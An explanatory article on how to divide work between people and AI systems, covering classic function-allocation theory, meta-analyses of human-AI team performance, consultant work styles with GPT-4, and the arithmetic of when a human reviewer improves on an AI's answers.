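# What People Should Do in Human-AI Teams: Catching Errors, Setting Goals and Supplying Context

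## What does it mean to divide work between people and AI?

Dividing work between people and AI means deciding which parts of a job a person does, which parts an AI system does, and how the parts fit together. Engineers and psychologists have asked this question about older machines since the mid-twentieth century, calling it function allocation. Software developers now face it daily because of coding agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop with outside tools: the software carries out the action the model chose, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task counts as complete. The agent often delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that developers inspect before merging it into the shared code.

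Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers cancel an order after paying. Someone has to set the goal by deciding whether customers can cancel for ten minutes or until the parcel leaves the building. The developer knows that the warehouse prints its packing lists at fixed hours and ships whatever is on them. Nothing in the code records this, so the developer has to supply it as context. The agent then proposes a message that recalls a cancelled order from the warehouse. The developer links this problem to an idea from another field. Email programs offer an "undo" button by holding each message back for a few seconds, and the developer suggests holding orders back in the same way. Finally, the developer reads the pull request and catches an error that gives two refunds to a customer who presses "cancel" twice.

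People who write about working with AI usually propose these four roles for the human side. Three of them match the contributions that *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) attributes to the developer: deciding what to ask, supplying relevant evidence and responding to the work. The example does not prove that a person has to fill any of the four. The agent might have thought of holding orders back, and a second agent might have found the double refund. The roles also don't come in a fixed order. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 11,579 recorded sessions by Tang and colleagues, who found that developers rarely specify a task at the start. They refine the request as they go and pass some of the understanding and checking to the agent.

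### Teams, augmentation and synergy

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces a single result. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, similarly define a team as members who work interdependently toward shared objectives, and note that calling an AI a teammate does not imply human-like agency. Other researchers also require features such as shared intentions, shared mental models and trust. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, argue that such definitions are too abstract to separate a teammate from a tool. The broad definition avoids this problem because a developer and a coding agent are a team whether or not the developer thinks of the agent as a colleague.

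A human-AI team can be judged by two standards. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone, and synergy means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a person alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI alone gets 80%, and the two together get 76%. This team achieves augmentation but not synergy, so if only accuracy mattered, it would be better to use the AI alone. Published experiments often show this pattern.

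Many authors call synergy complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as an inequality between the errors that the person, the AI and the team make on the same set of cases:

$$L_{team} < \min(L_{person}, L_{AI})$$

In the example, the team's error rate is 24%, which is lower than the person's 30% but higher than the AI's 20%. Augmentation requires only $L_{team} < L_{person}$, which is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person. Mark Steyvers and Aakriti Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the person can achieve it by always following the AI's advice. They add that this raises the question of why a person is involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

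Synergy is a narrower goal than it sounds because it is a relative measure. A team that scores 50% has synergy if the person alone scores 40% and the AI alone scores 45%, while the team at 76% does not. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers can compute synergy only afterwards, when they know the right answers, and that it leaves out the time and effort the collaboration took. A team that doubles its hours to gain one point of accuracy still has synergy.

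### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a system for air navigation and traffic control. To help decide which duties should go to controllers and which to machines, he and nine co-authors drew up a list of eleven abilities. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it. In paraphrase it runs:

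| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
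| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. But it compared people only with "present-day machines", and it came with a warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Computers have since overtaken people at storing facts. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a recent review, still divides abilities between people and machines, but it credits AI with pattern recognition, which the original list assigned to people. It also credits AI with data processing and tireless performance, and people with creativity, judgment and social intelligence.

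Perhaps that is because its principle is hard to dispute. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation: designers should automate a function if the machine does it better, and there is no sense in automating it otherwise. This defense supports the principle but not the list's specific entries, so designers still have to find out each time whether people or machines are currently better.

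A list of this kind also assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, instead described ten levels of automation for underwater vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms an operator controls from a distance. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. Slightly higher up, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six, it tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it. At level ten, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

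Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by dividing work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it), each with its own level of automation. For example, the shop's coding agent could work unsupervised while it searches the code and works out how orders reach the warehouse. It could then be limited to suggesting a design, and need approval before it changes the payment system.

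In a 2020 text hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that both schemes still imply that full automation is the goal, and that a single scale fits only situations where more automation means less human control. Many situations don't fit that description. For example, an agent that writes an entire change in a separate copy of the code is highly automated, but the developer can easily overrule it by discarding the copy with one command. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

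### Bainbridge's ironies

A list or a scale doesn't show how dividing the work will affect the person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered this question for industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people are badly placed to do either.

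Operators who take over from automation need skills that the automation has stopped them from practising. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may perform like a beginner again. They also lack an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand could come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal running.

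Watching an automatic system is no easier, even setting aside automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. The company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing the job well. A computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and has poor grounds for doing so. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, so the team lacked even augmentation. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

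The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies, and her cases involved decisions where minutes or seconds count. She granted that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A developer can usually take an hour to review a pull request, so her point about taking over in an emergency applies less to software. Her point about judging a system that is better than the judge still applies, and it becomes stronger as the system improves, unless checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

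### Why critics reject fixed lists

Bainbridge thought Fitts's approach was no longer sufficient, because it ignores how the person and computer work together and how the person stays competent. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected it outright because it assumes that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. ("MABA-MABA" abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at".) Machines improve, and automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A designer who hands a function to a machine therefore can't expect the person's remaining work to stay the same.

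Splitting a task also creates coordination work. A developer who writes a change alone knows what it is for and why each line is there, but has to put that knowledge into words when working with an agent. The practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) treat this as a separate skill. One of them, Simon Willison, pastes links to reported issues into the agent's session. Another keeps a file of standing instructions that has grown to about 800 lines and feels like "organizational scar tissue". Developers also have to sort through what the agent produced. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version. This suggests how much revision happens between the request and the result, though not all of the remaining code was wrong,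 since developers change their minds and agents rewrite their own drafts.

Dekker and Woods proposed replacing the question of who does what with the question of how to make people and automation "get along together". Their question is useful to a designer who has already decided to automate something, but it doesn't help with deciding whether to automate. Comparing the abilities of people and machines still seems necessary for that decision, provided the comparison is recent and the time and effort spent on coordination are subtracted from the gain.

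### Three arrangements

How much coordination a job needs depends a good deal on how the team is set up. In one common arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides, as when a doctor looks at a scan, sees the program's diagnosis and makes the final one. In another, the person and the AI do different subtasks. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of loan approvals, where the AI analyses the data and scores the risk, while loan officers decide the borderline cases and tell applicants the outcome. In a third, the AI acts and the person supervises, as developers usually do with coding agents.

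We can tell these arrangements apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. No one acts on the program's diagnosis, and the patient goes undiagnosed. The borderline loans remain undecided. But the coding agent finishes the job, and any errors remain unless someone steps in.

Many developers would like more checks than that. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Asked when an agent should pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Amazon has reportedly gone further and told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A compulsory sign-off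 turns supervision partly back into advice, because a person must decide before the change can go ahead.

Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five quite different kinds of team. They cite one study in which a person and an AI use facial recognition to control entry to a restricted building, and another in which two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission. They doubt that findings transfer freely between such set-ups. For the same reason, an experiment in which people accept or reject an AI's diagnosis is weak evidence about how well developers supervise an agent that works alone for hours.

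### Reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez and colleagues instead divide the work by mental function. In reasoning, the AI checks consistency, keeps track of the stated goals and raises objections, while people contribute context and ethical judgment. In memory, the AI stores and retrieves records, while people add unwritten know-how and check that the retrieved records are accurate and current. In attention, the AI scans everything all the time, while people interpret ambiguous or novel cases and decide where the team should look next. People also design the team itself, including who has authority over which decisions and when a case goes to someone more senior.

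Ferrario and colleagues call the framework high-level, neither formal nor prescriptive, and Gonzalez and colleagues concede that much of the evidence behind it comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Much of the framework compares the strengths of people and AI, as Fitts's list did for people and machines, and that part will probably become outdated as his list did. But Gonzalez and colleagues also argue that people should sign off on consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility, and this argument does not depend on how accurate the AI is. Even if an AI outperformed every loan officer in a bank, a rejected applicant would still be owed an answer from someone responsible for the decision.

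## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, which is called augmentation. But together they do worse than whichever of the two is better alone, so synergy, where the team beats both, is uncommon. The main evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered experiments in which people did a task with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The October 2026 run of their analysis pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average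 person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But the teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = -0.35).

That second figure rests on much less evidence, only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most experimenters never measured how well the AI did by itself. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the person improved on the AI or held it back. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outliers, the loss shrank to -0.20 but remained statistically significant. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

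The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments showed larger gains. This pattern can appear when researchers don't publish small experiments with disappointing results, although a standard test for missing experiments found none.

AI agents also did most of the meta-analysis, from finding the papers to copying out the numbers. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

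*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, found much the same pattern. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older AI, such as programs that classify images. Augmentation was *g* = 0.64 and synergy was *g* = -0.23. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the gap between augmentation and synergy seems to have persisted since generative AI arrived. It is less clear whether the gap holds for the strongest models of late 2026, because the newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the papers pass review.

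### Deciding and creating

In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options or estimate a number (*g* = -0.27). The estimate was positive for creation tasks, where people write or make something open-ended (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true average of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

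Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. Someone making a picture can come up with the idea and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their own answer and the AI's.

A less encouraging explanation is that the AI systems of that period were probably poor at much of the creative work, so a person could easily improve on them. The teams beat the AI alone by *g* = 1.07 on creation tasks, compared with 0.22 on decision tasks. In the 2026 data, people and generative AI perform about equally well on creation tasks, so the advantage found in 2024 may not last.

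### Which partner is stronger

In the 2024 analysis, whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the kind of task. When people were better, the teams beat the people alone by *g* = 0.46. When the AI was better, the teams beat the people alone by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. So the people who gained most from AI were often doing tasks that the AI would have done better alone.

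An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows both outcomes. The participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Only the task differed:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

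Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognize most birds will notice some of the AI's mistakes, but someone who does little better than chance on hotel reviews has no good way to choose between their own answer and the AI's. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis doesn't measure how well people choose. But when both partners answer every case, synergy requires choosing well, because the average of their two scores can't exceed the higher one.

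Experienced people don't always know when to follow an AI's advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 95 people to judge, with GPT-4's help, whether tutors had praised students correctly. The teams did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4 alone. Experienced tutors among the participants often overruled GPT-4 when it was right, while participants with no tutoring experience followed its advice more consistently and gained more from it. Tutoring experience would have helped the teams only if the experienced tutors had known when to overrule GPT-4.

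### Dividing the task

If the difficulty is choosing between two complete answers, a team might do better if each partner did a different part of the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance. The average of their four effect sizes was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been negative.

Two of the three experiments found synergy. In one, physical therapists looked at an AI's analysis of a patient and told it which features mattered. The AI then made the assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the team 93%. In the other, an AI learned to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than the person and gave the rest to the person. The person alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75% and the two together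 84%.

In the third experiment, an AI summarized online posts and a person edited the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote from scratch. Dividing the work didn't help here because the AI wrote the first drafts, and people were better at that.

In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work showed more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and more synergy (*p* = 0.031) than teams that didn't. The synergy result is weaker than it looks, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and a few *p*-values of this size would turn up by chance. Teams that divided the work could also show more synergy than other teams and still do worse than the AI alone.

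These comparisons are correlations. Each experimenter chose a task, a group of participants, an AI and a way of working together, and these choices tend to be related. For example, researchers who divide the work may pick tasks that are easy to divide, or design their experiments more carefully. The meta-analysis can't separate these influences because it examines one feature at a time. To find out whether dividing the work causes synergy, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to divided and undivided versions of the same task. The link between weaker AI and more synergy is also a correlation, so it isn't a reason to replace a good AI with a worse one.

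### What the averages mean for one workplace

Even a precise average would be a poor guide for a particular hospital or software company. Statisticians use *I*² to measure the share of variation between experiments that chance in sampling participants can't explain. In the 2026 analysis, it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. Nearly all of the variation therefore reflects real differences between experiments, such as who took part and what they were asked to do.

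The 2024 analysis also gives the variance of the true effects on synergy, which, unlike *I*², measures how far apart they are. The variance is 1.19, so its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two in five are positive, and 95% of them lie between roughly -2.4 and +1.9. Similarly, in the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) were positive. An employer who knows only that synergy is negative on average therefore knows little about their own team. They would learn more by testing the staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on a sample of past cases with known answers.

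Results can vary this much within one company using one model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, and others had GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants did up to 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe. In this half, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and gave answers that graders rated more highly than those of consultants without AI.

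The other half had to work out which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4. Among those who were also trained in how to prompt it, only 60% did. So the teams didn't even achieve augmentation on this task. The consultants with GPT-4 did write more persuasive recommendations, even when they recommended the wrong brand.

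### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments behind these averages may have been unfair to people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after they respond. Without this feedback, participants had little chance of finding out when the AI's answers were reliable and when their own were.

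Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in the experiments with and without feedback. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, within which the true average lies with 95% probability according to their model:

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | -0.17 (-0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (-0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | -0.31 (-0.48 to -0.11) | +0.30 (-0.18 to 0.48) |

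The difference in the first row is weak evidence that feedback matters, because the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The evidence in the second row is statistically stronger, with the data 21 times as likely, and the difference has a plausible reason. An explanation lets people see what the AI relied on, and the right answer lets them learn which explanations go with mistakes. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from at most four papers, and its interval still includes zero. No experimenter in the collection gave feedback to only some participants, so the papers with feedback may have found more synergy for some other reason. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the question.

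They also looked at three datasets that recorded people's answers case by case. When participants had useful signals to learn from, they gradually agreed more with an AI that was better than they were. That improves the team's results, but can only bring them up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people also have to learn where it goes wrong.

With practice, people can stop benefiting from an AI's help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with and without AI assistance. Between the first and third rounds of experiments, the accuracy of people working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and AI assistance then no longer helped them. Dividing the cases between people and the AI according to confidence was still more accurate than either alone, reaching 90.3% with a majority vote of the human raters.

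Outside the laboratory, people often learn the right answer late or not at all. A loan officer who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Software developers can find out within seconds that their code fails a test, though a design flaw may take months to appear. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback does little good when it is noisy or delayed, so their argument is most promising for jobs where someone can check the outcome soon. A later section covers ways to improve people's checking that don't depend on feedback.

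### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Most of these experiments fixed how the person and the AI would work together. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) instead describes what 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants did when they could use GPT-4 as they liked. Each consultant used interview notes and business data to write a memo advising a fictional company's chief executive which of its three brands to invest in. Graders scored the memos for the right choice of brand and for persuasiveness. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, interviewed the consultants afterwards.

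They sorted the consultants by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it:

- Cyborgs (60%) decided what to do but let the AI shape much of how they did it. They worked with it at every stage, broke the task into steps, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its own answers.
- Centaurs (14%) decided both and used the AI for particular jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, as Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* recounts.
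- Self-automators (27%) left both to the AI. They pasted in all the data, usually in one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the result without changing anything.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote memos as persuasive as the centaurs', but the AI sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer, even after they asked it to check its work. Self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos. Centaurs learned more about business analysis, cyborgs learned more about using AI, and self-automators learned neither. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, thinks self-automation is more common in ordinary offices, since these consultants were highly motivated and knew researchers were watching.

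These results don't show that everyone should work like a centaur. The consultants chose their own way of working, and the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. Only about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%) were centaurs. The task is a stronger reason for caution. It appears to be the brand task from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, in which 244 consultants also had GPT-4. The researchers designed that task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone who did the analysis themselves. On a task that GPT-4 could do well, self-automators might have been as accurate as anyone, and faster.

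In contrast, cyborgs did best in a small forecasting study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026). The researchers measured error with a scaled Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. Four AI models working alone averaged 5.5. The 24 "automators" scored 10.4, worse than the AI they relied on. The cyborgs scored 3.8, but their lead over the two best models, which scored 4.6 each, was not statistically significant. There were only nine cyborgs, and they scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Their personal traits may therefore have contributed as much to their success as the way they used the AI.

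## When can a person improve on an AI's answer?

A person with the final say improves on an AI's answers if they correct more errors than they introduce by overruling correct ones. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

### Four possible outcomes

When a person and an AI answer the same question separately, both can be right, both can be wrong, only the person can be right, or only the AI can be right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected both kinds of answer to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In the table, the person's answer is the most common one among three online raters, and the AI is Anthropic's Sonnet:

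| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Person wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The share of cases that only the person got right (12.7%) is the opportunity, and the share that only the AI got right (15.5%) is the risk. Imagine a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever at least one of the two is right. They would get every case that the AI got right, plus the opportunity:

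$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

The person's own accuracy of 62.5% plus the risk gives the same total. The perfect chooser therefore beats the better partner by the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 12.7 points here.

The size of the opportunity depends on how often the partners make different mistakes, as well as on how accurate they are. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. The opportunity is zero if they make the same mistakes, and 20 percentage points if they are never wrong on the same case, because a perfect chooser would then get everything right. This is one reason to have a person, rather than a second AI, check an AI's answers. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a perfect choice between the raters and one of the models.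 But they deliberately picked tasks that were hard for AI, so the opportunity in ordinary work is probably smaller.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a procedure that only selects between the person's answer and the AI's cannot do better than always picking the better one. To improve on that, the team needs an answer that neither partner gave. With numerical estimates, they can get one by averaging. If a parcel weighs 10 kg and the person guesses 8 kg while the AI guesses 12 kg, their average is exactly right. Yes-or-no questions have no middle answer of this kind.

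### The break-even rule

Real people are not perfect choosers. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *o* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

The first term covers the right answers that the person left alone, and the second covers the errors they corrected. The team beats the AI if this sum is larger than *a*, which simplifies to

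$$(1-a)c > a\,o$$

An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a person who corrects 40% of them fixes 40. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the person must spoil fewer than 40 of its 900 right answers, so *o*, the share of right answers they spoil, must be below 4.4%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it makes ten errors and the person fixes four. They must spoil fewer than four of its 990 right answers, so *o* must be below 0.4%.

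| AI's accuracy | Most the person can add, if *c* is 40% | *o* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 points | 17.1% |
| 80% | 8 points | 10.0% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2 points | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

To improve on the answers of an AI that is 90% accurate, a person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is 99% accurate, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

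As an AI improves, a person can therefore go from helping to harming the results without getting any worse at the job. Someone who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of right answers adds 1.3 points to an AI that is right 90% of the time, but takes 2.6 points away from one that is right 99% of the time. Their employer might not notice, because the team's accuracy still rises from 91.3% to 96.4% when the better AI replaces the weaker one. To see the harm, the employer would have to score the AI's answers separately. The example assumes that the correction rate, *c*, stays at 40%, but it may fall if the remaining errors are subtler. The next section covers measured correction rates.

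People can follow the rule by overriding the AI only when they have strong evidence that it is wrong. The developer at the online shop who suspects a double refund can run a test that presses "cancel" twice. If the test shows two refunds, the code is almost certainly wrong. A vague feeling that the code looks odd is much weaker evidence, especially if the agent is nearly always right.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and often they aren't. Stopping an agent from deleting a customer database may prevent a disaster, while stopping it needlessly delays its work by a few minutes. If an uncorrected error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit on *o* at 99% accuracy rises from 0.4% to about 8%, so a person can reduce the total harm from mistakes even while lowering the team's accuracy.

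### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for synergy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a fracture. They start from a requirement they call Agreement: if the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is final. The team's accuracy then depends on how it settles disagreements, and it has synergy exactly when two conditions hold:

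- Human Correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

The Human Correction condition restates the break-even rule. When the team chooses the person's answer over the AI's, it either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the team beats the AI if it does the first more often than the second. Algorithmic Correction is the equivalent condition for beating the person, and it covers the cases where the team chooses the AI's answer over the person's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself for the team to beat both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

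Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Their published counts also allow *c* and *o* to be worked out. Here *o* includes clinicians who saw the AI's right answer and kept their own wrong one:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final | *c* | *o* | Break-even *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
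| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
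| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |

Only the last three studies show synergy, and in all three the clinicians on their own were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the final decisions were better than the clinicians' own but worse than the AI's. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, while Human Correction failed in those four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent synergy by making people less ready to correct it.

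The counts support a simpler explanation, that these clinicians listened to the AI too little rather than too much. In the knee study, radiologists still corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, and they gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. But they kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right 238 times, and kept a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong 202 times. The other three failures show the same imbalance. When the AI is more accurate than the person, it is right in most disagreements, so people who defend all their answers equally firmly will keep more wrong answers than right ones in those cases.

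Seven studies are too few to settle which explanation is right, especially since five of them used a simulated AI. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, came from only seven orthopedists reading 12 images. The orthopedists also broke the Agreement requirement, because they found the right answer ten times when both they and the AI had been wrong, and abandoned the right answer 16 times when both had been right. A more general theorem by Campagner and colleagues covers such cases and still requires people to correct more answers than they spoil.

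### Why no fixed formula is safe

Even if people settle disagreements badly, a formula that uses only the two partners' probabilities can't guarantee good results. Such a formula could average the probabilities, for example, or follow whichever partner is more certain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, on yes-or-no questions, any such formula does worse than the less accurate partner in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same partner. The proof assumes that both partners are calibrated, meaning that if a partner gives a group of patients a 20% chance of being ill, 20% of them are ill.

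A small example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of illness for 16 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 75% | 20% |
| 1 | Healthy | 75% | 0% |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Three of the four patients whom the doctor puts at 75% are ill, as are three of the 15 whom the AI puts at 20%. If we add 16 more patients with the doctor's and the AI's estimates swapped, the doctor and the AI each get 28 of the 32 patients right. A formula that follows the more certain partner gets only 26 right, because it misses all six patients who are ill. Averaging the two estimates also gets 26 right, for the same reason.

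Calibration shows how often patients given a 20% estimate are ill overall, but not how often they are ill when the other partner says 75%. In this example, a formula that answered "ill" for every such pair would make no mistakes. At another hospital, most patients with the same pair of estimates might be healthy. To check, the hospital would need both partners' estimates and the true diagnoses for past patients.

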